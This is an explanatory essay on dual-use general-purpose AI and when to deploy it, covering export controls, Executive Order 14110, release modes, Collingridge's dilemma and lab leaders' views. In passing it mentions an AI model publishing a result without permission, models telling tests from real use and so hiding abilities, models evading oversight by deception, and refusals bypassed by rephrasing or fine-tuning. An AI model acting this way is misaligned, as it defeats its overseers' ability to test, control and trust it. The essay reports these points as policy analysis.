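# Dual-use AI and the decision to deploy it

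## What "dual-use" means for general-purpose AI

A dual-use technology serves both beneficial and harmful ends or, in an older sense, both civilian and military ones. Rockets, nuclear reactors and research on pathogens are familiar examples. In the 2020s governments began to apply the term to general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into many products. These include the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write prose and computer code in response to requests in everyday language. People in the field call the most capable models at a given time frontier models.

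The developer of such a model must decide whether to deploy it, for whom, when, and with which safeguards. Safeguards are measures that prevent or detect misuse, such as trained refusals, filters, identity checks and monitoring. The decision is difficult because the developer usually cannot sell the useful ability without the dangerous one.

Finding flaws in software is a dual-use task. For example, a model might read the code of a program that many hospitals run and find a routine that copies incoming data into memory without checking its length. The model points to the line and writes an input that makes the program crash. The program's maintainers can use the line to see what to repair and the input to test the repair, or "patch". A thief can use the same answer and, with some more work, turn the input into an "exploit", a way to take over a hospital's machine.

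AI models are already finding security flaws in software. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, identified thousands of "zero-day" flaws (ones unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers in April 2026. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the model as notably able to find and exploit serious flaws.

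### Three senses of the term

Export control uses the narrowest sense of "dual-use", which covers items with both civilian and military uses. Exporters need a government licence to send these items abroad. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a brief from a Brussels think tank, takes this sense from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement that 42 countries recognise. The agreement grew out of a Cold War export-control body. The European Union has its own rules in Regulation 2021/821.

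According to CFG, both cover software made specifically for developing weapons but exclude software that is "generally available to the public". A general-purpose model seems to be excluded on both grounds, since nobody made it for weapons and anybody can use it. Oddly, the more widely a developer distributes a model, the more clearly the exemption applies. Writing in about mid-2024, CFG found no widely accepted multilateral list that named advanced AI models as dual-use, and noted that the EU's AI Act does not use the term for models.

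The military sense of "dual-use" matters most where states monitor each other. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper by an OpenAI employee, starts from the security dilemma in international relations, in which a state that cannot read its neighbour's intentions may assume the worst and arm itself, and the neighbour then does the same. Hickey borrows two measures from Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception*. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell civilian use from military use, and integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in both sectors. Technologies with high integration and low distinguishability are the hardest for outsiders to monitor, and Hickey places general-purpose models in or near this category. The paper rates distinguishability separately for each component, as very low for algorithms, medium for software and high for military hardware. These ratings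 are Hickey's judgement, based on argument and analogy rather than measurement.

In the life sciences, "dual-use" applies to research. CFG mentions a US rule on pathogens under which research is dual-use if it might affect public health and safety, crops, animals, the environment or national security, even if it has no military use. An experiment that shows how a virus enters human cells can help someone make a vaccine or a more harmful virus. The worry is about the knowledge itself, which customs checks can't stop.

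AI policy mostly uses "dual-use" in its broadest sense, for technology that can be used for both good and harm. The harm may come from an army, a criminal gang or a single person. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency, includes generating child sexual abuse material among the misuses, although this has no military purpose.

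The hospital flaw is dual-use in all these senses. A military cyber unit could use it, readers of a paper on the method could learn to find similar flaws, and a gang could use it to hold the hospital to ransom. But each sense leads to very different controls. Export licensing, for example, can stop a sale abroad but not one to a domestic customer.

### The definition in Executive Order 14110

The United States tried to write the broad sense of "dual-use" into policy in Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 3(k) of the order (Federal Register, 2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a foundation model that meets a series of conditions. A foundation model is a large model that serves as the base for many later uses.

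Some of them concern how developers make the model. It must be "trained on broad data", which excludes a system trained only on chess games or X-rays. It "generally uses self-supervision", which means it learns by predicting parts of the data from other parts, such as the next word of a text, so nobody has to label examples by hand. And it contains "at least tens of billions of parameters". Parameters, or model weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model.

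The model must also be "applicable across a wide range of contexts". The definition never mentions benefits, so a reader has to infer the beneficial half of "dual-use" from this clause alone.

The definition also requires that the model "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The words about modification matter because of fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised set of data and costs far less than the original training. A model that is mediocre at finding software flaws but becomes good at it after cheap fine-tuning meets this condition even before it is fine-tuned.

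The order gives three examples of such tasks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- powerful cyberattacks, through automated discovery and exploitation of flaws in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight by deception or obfuscation.

The words "such as by" introduce the three examples, so the list is open-ended. Evading control fits poorly with the other two, because a person uses a model to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, whereas a model could in principle deceive its overseers without any ill-meaning user. NIST seems to have had trouble deciding where it belongs. The first draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) included deception and obfuscation in its opening list of misuses, but the January 2025 draft omits them from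 the corresponding list.

Under the final sentence of the definition, a model qualifies even if its developer supplies it with technical safeguards against the unsafe abilities. A chatbot that refuses every request for an exploit is still a dual-use foundation model, because the underlying model is able to write one. The 2025 draft from NIST gives a practical reason for being this strict. Models that have learned to decline harmful requests often comply when someone rephrases the request or adds text to it.

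The size condition is the weakest part of the definition. In a report on models with public weights, NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, pointed out that the AI field doesn't require a "foundation model" to have tens of billions of parameters, and that not every foundation model has dual-use abilities. NIST adds that many smaller, specialised models can also do harm. The order's reporting rules partly reflect this. Developers of potential dual-use foundation models had to tell the government their training plans, who held the weights and how they were protected, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Until the Commerce Department settled the technical conditions, this duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand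 times lower. Developers can know the number of operations in advance, but according to NIST such measures have an uncertain relationship to a model's abilities and the risk of misuse.

Section 4.3 of the same order told the Defense and Homeland Security departments to run pilot projects to find and fix flaws in critical government software, and suggested large language models as one of the tools. Section 3(k) lists the same ability to find software flaws as a danger.

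The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. A later order, in the Federal Register (2025), directed presidential advisers to review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under the rescinded order. NIST's two drafts were based on the rescinded order, and their status is unclear. On March 2, 2026, NIST still listed both as current drafts, but the same list included drafts from 2020 and 2021, so being listed is weak evidence that anyone is working on them. However, Executive Gov, a trade outlet, reports that NIST planned to use the draft text for a series of "overlays", which are sets of security controls adapted to AI systems.

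In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service likens this category to the sensors, lasers and avionics controlled under the Wassenaar Arrangement. A classified test of cyber abilities determines which models are covered. Conner (2026) pointed out in mid-October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, that the administration had still not published the framework. The 2023 definition is no longer binding, but its description of the models it covers is public.

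### Why the older controls fit badly

Uranium enrichment is the standard example of a dual-use technology that states know how to monitor. Enriched uranium fuels power stations and, at much higher enrichment, bombs. Inspectors can count the plants, weigh the material entering and leaving them, and measure how far it has been enriched. Hickey stresses that the material is traceable and leaves a detectable footprint, so inspectors can monitor it without exposing a state's other secrets.

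The better a model gets at finding the hospital flaw, the more it helps both the maintainer and the thief. Skill at reading code has no threshold, like a degree of uranium enrichment, beyond which it serves only attackers, and a developer who trained the skill away would take it from the maintainer as well as the thief. Hickey makes the same point about planning, since military strategy and running a business both need strategic awareness and long-term planning. A model for medical diagnosis could also help with battlefield triage.

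According to Hickey, whether a system is civilian or military depends on who is using it, and the provider of a model often sees only a request to examine some code. Specialised hardware reveals more about its purpose. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile-defence system whose narrower machine-learning models can help stop short- and medium-range missiles but would do poorly at most other jobs. By deploying Aegis, the United States could signal to Russia that it was guarding against Iran, whereas deploying a general model would give no such signal.

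AI models are also easier to copy than enriched uranium. To make more enriched uranium, a state needs more uranium and more time in the plant. A model's weights are stored in files that Hickey describes as relatively small, which someone could move or steal without being easily detected. The expensive stage is pre-training, the first long round of training on vast amounts of data. Anyone who obtains the pre-trained model avoids that expense and can fine-tune it for a new purpose at little cost.

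Nobody quite knows what a general-purpose model can do. Unlike a missile's range, which its makers can state, a model's abilities have to be "revealed", in Hickey's word, through tests, trial prompts and monitoring. Both Hickey and NIST hold that abilities in a particular domain are hard to predict before training, and CFG adds that some risky abilities may emerge only after testing. An export-control list names its items in advance, which works poorly when a customer may be the first to discover that a model can find flaws in a kind of program nobody had tried it on.

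Hardware is the closest thing AI has to uranium. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and training a frontier model uses enough power and gives off enough heat that satellites and sensors might detect it. Hickey thinks this kind of tracking is promising but coarse, because chips also go into phones, games and finance, and limits on them hold back both civilian and military work. CFG makes a similar point about scale, noting that several American universities hold 100 to 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips for ordinary research. Counting chips may show who can train a large model, but it shows very little about how people use existing models.

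### If every tool is dual-use

Vaynman and Volpe remark that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree. A sceptic could object that a kitchen knife, a chemistry textbook and a search engine all help both good and bad people, so calling a model dual-use doesn't help a developer decide whether to release it.

"Dual-use" does fail in this way as a yes-or-no label, but it is informative as a matter of degree. Order 14110 had language for three measures: severity ("serious risk"), reach (a "wide range of potential targets") and skill saved ("substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts"). A knife can kill, but its reach is short. A textbook may contain dangerous information, but the reader still has to master it. The flaw-finding model raises concerns on all three measures. A crash could stop a hospital's work. The same flaw is in every copy of the program, and one person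 can run the model against hundreds of other programs, perhaps without ever having learned to write an exploit. Hickey adds a comparison with the AI in a self-driving car, whose narrow knowledge confines the possible harm to one domain.

This answer seems right but incomplete, because the order never says how much is "serious" or "substantial". Somebody has to set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. The skill a model saves its user also has to be measured against a baseline. The usual term is uplift, which means how much better a person does a task with the model than with the tools already available. Marginal risk is the risk a whole release adds beyond what existing tools and rival models already make possible.

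The three measures also apply differently across fields. NIST notes that serious harm usually takes a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only a few of them. A biological weapon requires materials and laboratory work, and controls on those materials may matter more than any information the model provides. An attack on software needs little beyond a computer and a connection, so the same reduction in the skill required probably takes the attacker closer to the end of the chain. Hickey wrote in July 2024 that models were still very limited in their ability to inflict harm. After Mythos, that judgement looks out of date for software, though it may still hold for biology.

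Severity, reach and skill saved also bear on a model's benefits, which the order's definition leaves out. A small supplier of hospital software with no security staff can now use a model to look for flaws in its own code, and one patch protects every customer who installs it. So a high score on all three isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It does distinguish a model that finds software flaws from a kitchen knife, and it shows where a careless decision to release or withhold would do the most harm.

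### How a model reaches its users

What a developer can still do about misuse depends largely on who holds the weights.

Internal deployment means a developer uses a model in its own work, before or without any public release. For example, engineers might use the flaw-finder to check the company's own servers. Outsiders cannot query the model, but they might steal it. This helps explain why Order 14110 required developers to report their training plans and how they protected model weights, even before a product launch.

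With hosted access, the model stays on its provider's computers, and customers send requests through a website or an API, which lets their own programs call the model. The provider can monitor use, tighten a filter overnight or close an account. It has a chance to notice if one customer asks for working exploits against the software of forty unrelated companies, but a single request about one program gives it much less information.

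Trusted access is meant to fill that gap by offering fuller capabilities to users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. The maintainer of the hospital program can then get the exploit that an anonymous account would be refused. Hickey suggested something similar for vetted researchers in 2024, and Anthropic has done it with Mythos, which according to Mondaq went to roughly 50 organisations at first and then to 200. The provider checks the customer but cannot guarantee what every employee of that customer does afterwards.

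A developer can move through these forms gradually. In a staged release, the developer gives larger groups access over time, or releases stronger versions over time. Iterative deployment is the broader practice of releasing a series of tested systems and using experience with each to correct the next. Both differ from release-and-see, in which the developer releases a system first and learns its effects from what users do.

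In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending its code to an outside company, and researchers can study and adapt the model without asking permission. But the developer no longer sees the requests, and users can fine-tune the refusals away. If someone later discovers that the model finds software flaws that no test had covered, the developer can warn the software's makers and help them write patches, but it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

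## Why decide before release instead of releasing to find out

Deciding before release means that a developer tests a model, estimates what people could do with it and settles who gets access before anyone outside the company has it. The developer may still choose to release the model to everybody. The argument for this is that the developer should look for serious harm first, so that users and bystanders aren't the ones who discover it.

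1. Some of the harms a model can contribute to are large and permanent.
2. A released ability spreads faster than institutions adapt to it.
3. Many of the people harmed did not choose the risk.
4. Tests before release can reveal enough to act on.
5. Therefore the developer should decide whether and how to release a model before it does so.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the delay does less harm than it prevents. Opponents direct much of their case against that assumption.

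### Permanent harm and permanent release

Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model can't tell whether releasing it would do more harm than good. The developer can still publish the weights after waiting three months, but can't take them back once they are published. Waiting therefore has value, because it keeps both choices open while the developer learns more. This argument from irreversibility gets stronger as the possible harm gets worse and as the developer expects to learn more from the delay.

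Waiting can also do permanent damage. A patient may die during a three-month delay for want of a treatment that the model would have helped someone find, and releasing the model later can't undo that. So the fact that release is irreversible doesn't justify waiting by itself. The decision also depends on how large the possible harms are on each side and whether anyone uses the time, since a developer that runs no tests gains nothing by waiting.

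A release that is easy to reverse can also lead to permanent harm. If a hosted model helps a gang shut down a hospital, nothing the provider does later will restore the care that patients missed. But the provider can close the account and block similar requests, which helps protect other hospitals. Developers mostly lose this control when they release a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, notes that sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual misusers. But anyone who has stored a copy can keep using it and pass it on. The developer can publish a safer version, but users don't have to install it.

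Hosted access is somewhat less reversible than it looks. After the provider closes an account, the customer still has any exploit the model wrote. Attackers could also steal the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of this kind as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### Spread and Collingridge's dilemma

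David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, change has become slow and expensive. He called this the "dilemma of control".

Collingridge used the car as an example, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars worked and how drivers used them, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Today everyone knows about the effects, but change is hard. Collingridge attributed this difficulty to entrenchment, in which other technologies grow up around the first one, so that changing it means changing many things at once.

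AI models have spread much faster than cars did. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week about three years after ChatGPT launched. They also note that the best systems improve from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Adoption is uneven, and in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America it is probably below 10 percent. Low adoption in these regions offers limited reassurance, because a handful of attackers is enough to exploit the hospital flaw, while protection requires thousands of hospitals to install the patch.

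The provider of a hosted model keeps technical control, but entrenchment still limits what it can do. A few models now support applications in healthcare, finance and education, and withdrawing or altering one disrupts everybody who has built on it. Open weights pose a worse problem than the car did, because the developer gives up control with the first downloads, when people know least about the effects. Control over the car weakened over decades, as people learned what it did.

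Collingridge's solution was to make decisions that are easy to correct, rather than to predict better. By his definition, people can discover a mistake in such a decision quickly and cheaply, and its costs are small and easy to remove. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, stress that he also wanted people to avoid decisions that can't be taken in steps. His views partly support both sides. His doubts about foresight favour learning from use, but publishing a dangerous model's weights is close to a perfect example of the decisions he warned against.

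Croy found a weakness in this advice. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend. That requires estimating how often things will go wrong and how badly, which Collingridge had said nobody could do early on. Croy answers that some technologies are more predictable than others. The effects of the electric car in 1990, for example, were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Frontier models seem to fall somewhere in between, since each new model resembles the last one and its developer has seen how people misused the earlier model. This is a reason to expect tests before release to be useful, though not to give a complete forecast.

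### People who did not choose the risk

If a gang uses the flaw-finder to attack a hospital, the patients, unlike someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice, never chose to use the model, and most will never learn that it played a part. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure. Many harms fall on third parties instead of the company, so the company has too little reason to invest in prevention. Lawsuits could make the company pay for some of the harm, but it is unclear how well existing liability law can do this, because victims struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice.

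All this applies to both open weights and hosted access, although a hosted provider may have records that would help a victim or the police.

However, people also bear the risks of restraint without choosing them. Nobody asks patients, for example, whether the maintainer of their hospital's software should have to wait for the model. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety*, an early statement of its policy, argues that everyone affected by AI should have a significant say in its development, and that releasing systems gradually has helped because people could join the discussion with first-hand experience. This argument has some merit, since few people could have formed a useful opinion of chatbots from a description, but having a say after a release isn't the same as consenting to it.

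The point about unchosen risk seems to be a better argument for involving people besides the developer than for deciding at any particular time. Choosing those people is an old problem. Genus and Stirling complain that Collingridge never explained how to identify the affected parties in advance.

### What tests can reveal

Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview is probably the clearest case of a developer learning enough to decide before a general release. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the company tested how often its models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic could see the risk from these tests without waiting for a break-in, and in April 2026 it limited the model to selected partners for defensive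 work.

These are the company's own figures, but the general trend had some outside support. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said that AI-written security reports had been obviously wrong or of low quality until a sudden change about a month earlier.

Results on biological weapons have been less clear. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. They did so even though being unable to rule out a danger is a weaker reason to act than evidence that the danger exists.

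Tests also miss a great deal. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and real-world behaviour the "evaluation gap". Many benchmarks don't capture the ability they were designed to measure, and testers can't imagine every use. Researchers have got past some models' refusals by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from ordinary use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

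A developer learns more from a positive result than from a negative one, because a model that writes a working exploit in a test has the ability to do so, while a model that fails may only have had the wrong prompt. A hosted provider can accept some of this uncertainty because it can still correct problems the tests missed after release. A developer that publishes weights can't, and must also test what the model could do after other people modify it. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it adversarially fine-tuned versions of them and reported that they did not reach its threshold for high capability.

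So the claim that tests reveal enough is weakest for open weights, where a mistake would also do the most harm. This is a reason for developers to require much stronger negative results before publishing weights than before opening a hosted service, rather than a reason to dismiss testing.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a related problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". The abilities of general-purpose AI change quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. If a government acts early, it may introduce rules that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Governments also can't see some of the evidence, because developers keep much of what they know about training data and internal tests to themselves.

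Collingridge worried about technologies becoming entrenched, and the evidence dilemma adds the risk that bad rules can become entrenched too. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, emphasizes this risk in Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). He cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that agencies had never updated 68 percent of US federal regulations. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law-review article, goes further and argues that answering rapid technical change with equally rapid lawmaking is often a mistake.

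A developer deciding about a single model has an easier task than a legislature because it can hold the model back for eight weeks, run more tests and then change its mind without repealing a law. The evidence dilemma is a good reason for governments to be careful with lasting rules, but a much weaker reason for a company to skip a short delay.

### The case for learning from use

People who reject the argument for deciding everything before release can instead support iterative deployment, which keeps the tests before release and adds lessons from use. This is a more serious alternative than simply releasing a system to find out what happens.

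The best-known defence of releasing to find out is OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in one jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. On that view, safety lessons would come from treating each current system with more caution than its abilities seemed to deserve, and OpenAI cites its withholding of GPT-2 in 2019 as an example. The company now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. It therefore argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

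Real users do things that testers don't think of. A hospital with old equipment, a bored teenager and a professional fraudster will each find different faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. When OpenAI's staff used it, the model did unwanted things that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access.

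OpenAI took this as support for iterative deployment. In 2025 the company had written about putting the benefits of AI into people's hands, but in 2026 it stressed limited access, close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. Even this small internal deployment had effects outside the company. In one incident the model published a result without permission, and other people had used the result before OpenAI withdrew it.

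Gradual release also gives society time to adapt. A school that sees a chatbot write mediocre essays can change its exams before a better chatbot arrives. If developers withheld their models for five years and then released the best one, schools, courts and hospitals would have to adapt to five years of progress at once. Withholding models can therefore make the eventual change larger, and keeping each change small requires fairly frequent releases.

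Learning about a stronger model by releasing a weaker one depends on smooth progress in the skills that matter. The Decoder reports that scores on a test of reproducing known software flaws rose from 66.6 percent for Opus 4.6 to 83.1 percent for Mythos Preview, which looks like a moderate step, but the results on Firefox exploits look like a jump. Releasing Opus 4.6 could have taught Anthropic a lot about finding flaws but rather little about a model that routinely exploits them.

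Delay also does harm, which is harder to see than the harm from a bad release. This is the main theme of the literature on "permissionless innovation", the view that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking first. Thierer, in *Permissionless Innovation*, argues that requiring innovators to get officials' approval will lead to fewer services, higher prices and slower growth. His 2022 essay adds that early restrictions stop the trial and error through which engineers find faults, so engineers can miss harms as well as benefits. He cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people who insist on knowing the outcome before they act will never act.

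Delaying release can do concrete harm to software defence. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. The flaw was there whether or not anyone released the model. Each week that the maintainers of other programs go without such a tool gives someone else more time to find their flaws first.

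Restricting a model also gives power to both those who grant access and those who receive it. Anthropic's main partners for Mythos Preview included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups, but a small supplier of hospital software still had reason to feel left out. Legal restrictions can have a similar effect. In his testimony to a congressional subcommittee, *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025), Thierer quotes the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful", since large firms can afford to comply with complicated rules and small ones often can't.

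These arguments make a strong case against long delays and against making every developer ask for permission, but a much weaker one against a developer testing its own model for a few weeks. Thierer is mostly writing about what the law should require, and a company can restrain itself without any law. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI also allows for restraint. It says that if a model's risks become unacceptable, it may limit the model to trusted users, deploy it in constrained settings, or release tools the AI developed instead of the AI itself.

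The remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objects that the statement subtly tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If he is right, OpenAI could drift from iterative deployment to releasing models to find out whether they are dangerous, without announcing the change. The company would still run tests, but almost no result would stop a launch.

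### Bad advice and weapons help

Suppose a company runs a health chatbot on its own computers and trains it to sound warmer. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice. These models had benchmark scores similar to those of more reliable models, so running the same benchmarks for another month would not have exposed the problem.

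Use can expose flaws in a model. For example, a few doctors might complain that a company's chatbot agrees with patients who want to stop taking their medicine. The company could search its records, find the pattern, write a test for it, and restore last month's version while it retrains the new one. Every user would get the correction at once, because the company controls the only copy. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite covered more than 300,000 real medical interactions and found unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark scores. It would be hard to collect evidence on that scale without letting people use the models.

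Some patients will have followed the bad advice before the correction, and a few may have been seriously harmed. Correcting the chatbot stops the harm from growing, but it doesn't excuse a company that could have found the fault by asking three doctors to try the chatbot for a week.

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that is good at biology. In testing, the model refused to help with weapons. Five months later, researchers find that a cheap round of fine-tuning removes the refusals, and that the model then corrects a novice's mistakes in growing a dangerous pathogen. The developer takes the files down, but thousands of people already have copies, and the developer has no record of what they asked the model. The people who got dangerous help won't report it, and the first sign could be an outbreak that investigators never connect to the model.

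A developer can use what it learns from a release to make its next model safer, but other people have to defend against misuse of the model already published. For instance, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can stockpile vaccines.

The model may turn out to add little. Bengio and colleagues say it is still difficult to assess how far material barriers hold such people back. But the developer can't settle the question by releasing the model and watching, because only an attack would settle it. Months without one would prove little, since such attacks are rare anyway.

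Thierer's writing makes room for this case, but how much depends on whether a harm must meet one of his criteria or all of them. His May 2022 essay reserves the most extreme precautions for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic "or" directly threatening to life and limb. Three months earlier, in Technology Liberation Front's *The Precautionary Principle* (2022), he had limited even light precaution to threats that are tangible, immediate, irreversible "and" catastrophic. The published biology model easily passes the looser test. It might fail the stricter one, because a developer that can't rule out a danger has trouble showing that the danger is tangible or immediate. His 2025 testimony does at least give federal bodies a role in overseeing the safety of frontier models.

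### When learning from release is defensible

Collingridge's definition of an easily corrected decision suggests most of the conditions. One is that the steps are small, so that a mistake does little harm. A developer can keep a step small by limiting how many people use the model or how much ability it adds, preferably both. But Bengio and colleagues warn that each release of open weights may add an acceptable amount of risk while the total becomes substantial. So a developer should compare a new model with what was available a year or two ago, as well as with a rival model from last month.

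The harm also has to be observable. Bad medical advice produces complaints and leaves records, but a thief's request to the flaw-finder looks like a maintainer's, and a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet. Before relying on monitoring, a developer should be able to say what the harm would look like in its records and roughly how long it would take to notice. If it would learn of the harm only from news reports, its plan amounts to releasing to find out.

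Releasing a model to find out its effects requires being able to withdraw access, which developers cannot do once they publish the weights. Publishing them may still be reasonable, but developers have to justify it with tests done beforehand and with what similar models already allow, not with a promise to learn and correct. Providers can usually withdraw hosted access, but this becomes harder once hospitals and banks depend on the model. A sensible provider would plan for withdrawal before then, for instance by keeping the previous version running.

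The last condition is that somebody must be obliged to act on what the developer sees. Collingridge's definition leaves this out and covers only how easily people can correct a mistake. Competition makes the condition difficult to meet, because a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. OpenAI did pause its long-running model, but only its own staff were using it, and pausing a product that millions of people pay for is much harder. One possible arrangement is a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision. The Regulatory Review's *How Congress Can Rescue AI Innovation from a 50-State Maze* (2025) recommends sandboxes as a formal version of trial and error. A company can also bind itself in advance. A developer that intends to learn from release should be able to say before the launch who can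 order a pause and what evidence would oblige that person to do it.

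## What AI lab leaders say about "move fast and break things"

"Move fast and break things" is an old Facebook motto. According to a January 2023 TIME profile of the AI researcher Demis Hassabis, it encouraged engineers to release technology first and fix any problems later.

The "move fast and break things" approach helped Facebook grow to 3 billion users, and a generation of start-ups copied it. But Facebook was not ready for some of what people posted, which according to TIME included false information, hate speech and incitement to genocide.

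A company can work quickly and still refuse to release anything it hasn't tested, so people can accept only half of the motto. In 2025 Hassabis praised moving fast but objected to breaking things. By late 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted the industry to slow down.

### Understanding before wide release

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and ran it until August 2026, from 2014 as part of Google. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) recalls that Hassabis gave TIME an interview in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," Hassabis said. He thought AI would soon be able to make tools that could deeply damage civilisation. He compared some people in his field to experimenters who don't realise the material they are holding is dangerous, and said the public are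 the guinea pigs.

Hassabis called AI a "dual purpose technology" when Perrigo interviewed him again in 2025. A system that looks for cures could find toxins instead if someone inverted its goal. Society therefore has to give good actors access to the technology while keeping it from bad ones, whether individuals or rogue nations. He called this a really hard conundrum, and wanted international standards for how companies build and deploy AI systems. Such standards might settle which checks a developer runs, but a provider couldn't use them to identify which of its users are bad actors.

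In Athens in September 2025, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis about the motto directly, according to the official transcript, *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ conversation with Demis Hassabis* (Greek Prime Minister's Office, 2025). He said that relentless progress had produced much of modern technology, but that people should be more careful with something as transformative as AI. He wanted developers to use the scientific method and to understand their systems as well as possible "before they're deployed really widely", though he accepted that they would still get some things wrong.

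Hassabis doesn't clearly disagree with iterative deployment, because the word "widely" allows a small release from which the developer learns. He differs from the Facebook motto in wanting researchers to find most faults before the general public depends on the system. But he didn't say how much understanding is enough, so a developer in a hurry could easily claim to have met his standard.

He was more concrete at a summit in Dublin on October 14, 2026. Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* reports that he wanted to give defenders new systems, perhaps before general release, so that they could repair software before attackers got the same tools. This would be a form of trusted access. topontiki.gr's *Ανησυχία για τα χακαρίσματα από AI Agents* (2026) adds that he wanted a certification process that was proportionate to the risks and could change quickly with the technology.

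Hassabis is willing to give technology away. DeepMind's AlphaFold system predicts the 3D structures of proteins, and the company published those predictions for free. In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, he said that three million researchers in 190 countries used AlphaFold (transcript in McDowell, 2026). But at the same event he asked supporters of open-source AI how they planned to deal with the "bad actor problem", according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026).

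These positions are compatible because a database of protein structures helps with far fewer tasks than a general model. Narrow systems aren't always safe, though. TIME's profile mentions researchers who found that an AI system they were building to design drugs could easily be repurposed to make deadly new chemicals.

### Why careful companies still hurry

At Stanford, Hassabis described the release of AI models as a prisoners' dilemma, a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

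Suppose two companies have each built a flaw-finding model. If both spend three months testing, they share the market and probably avoid a disaster. If only one tests, the other takes most of the customers. If neither tests, they still share the market but run a much greater risk of disaster. Each company does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does, so both release early. In Hassabis's words, "a defector has some advantage", because making a model safer is harder than releasing it and seeing what happens.

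If Hassabis is right, companies may follow the Facebook motto even when nobody in charge believes in it. This is a harder problem than the careless attitude he criticised in 2022, since persuading people to be careful wouldn't solve it. He concluded that some form of government involvement is part of the answer, and that the matter was urgent. He also worried that rules would go out of date, since anything a government had written two years earlier would now be "ancient history".

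The dilemma only arises if early release is the better choice for each company. A disaster would hurt the company that caused it, and a bank might pay more for a properly tested model. The companies also face the same choice with every new model, so one can hold back on the condition that the others do too.

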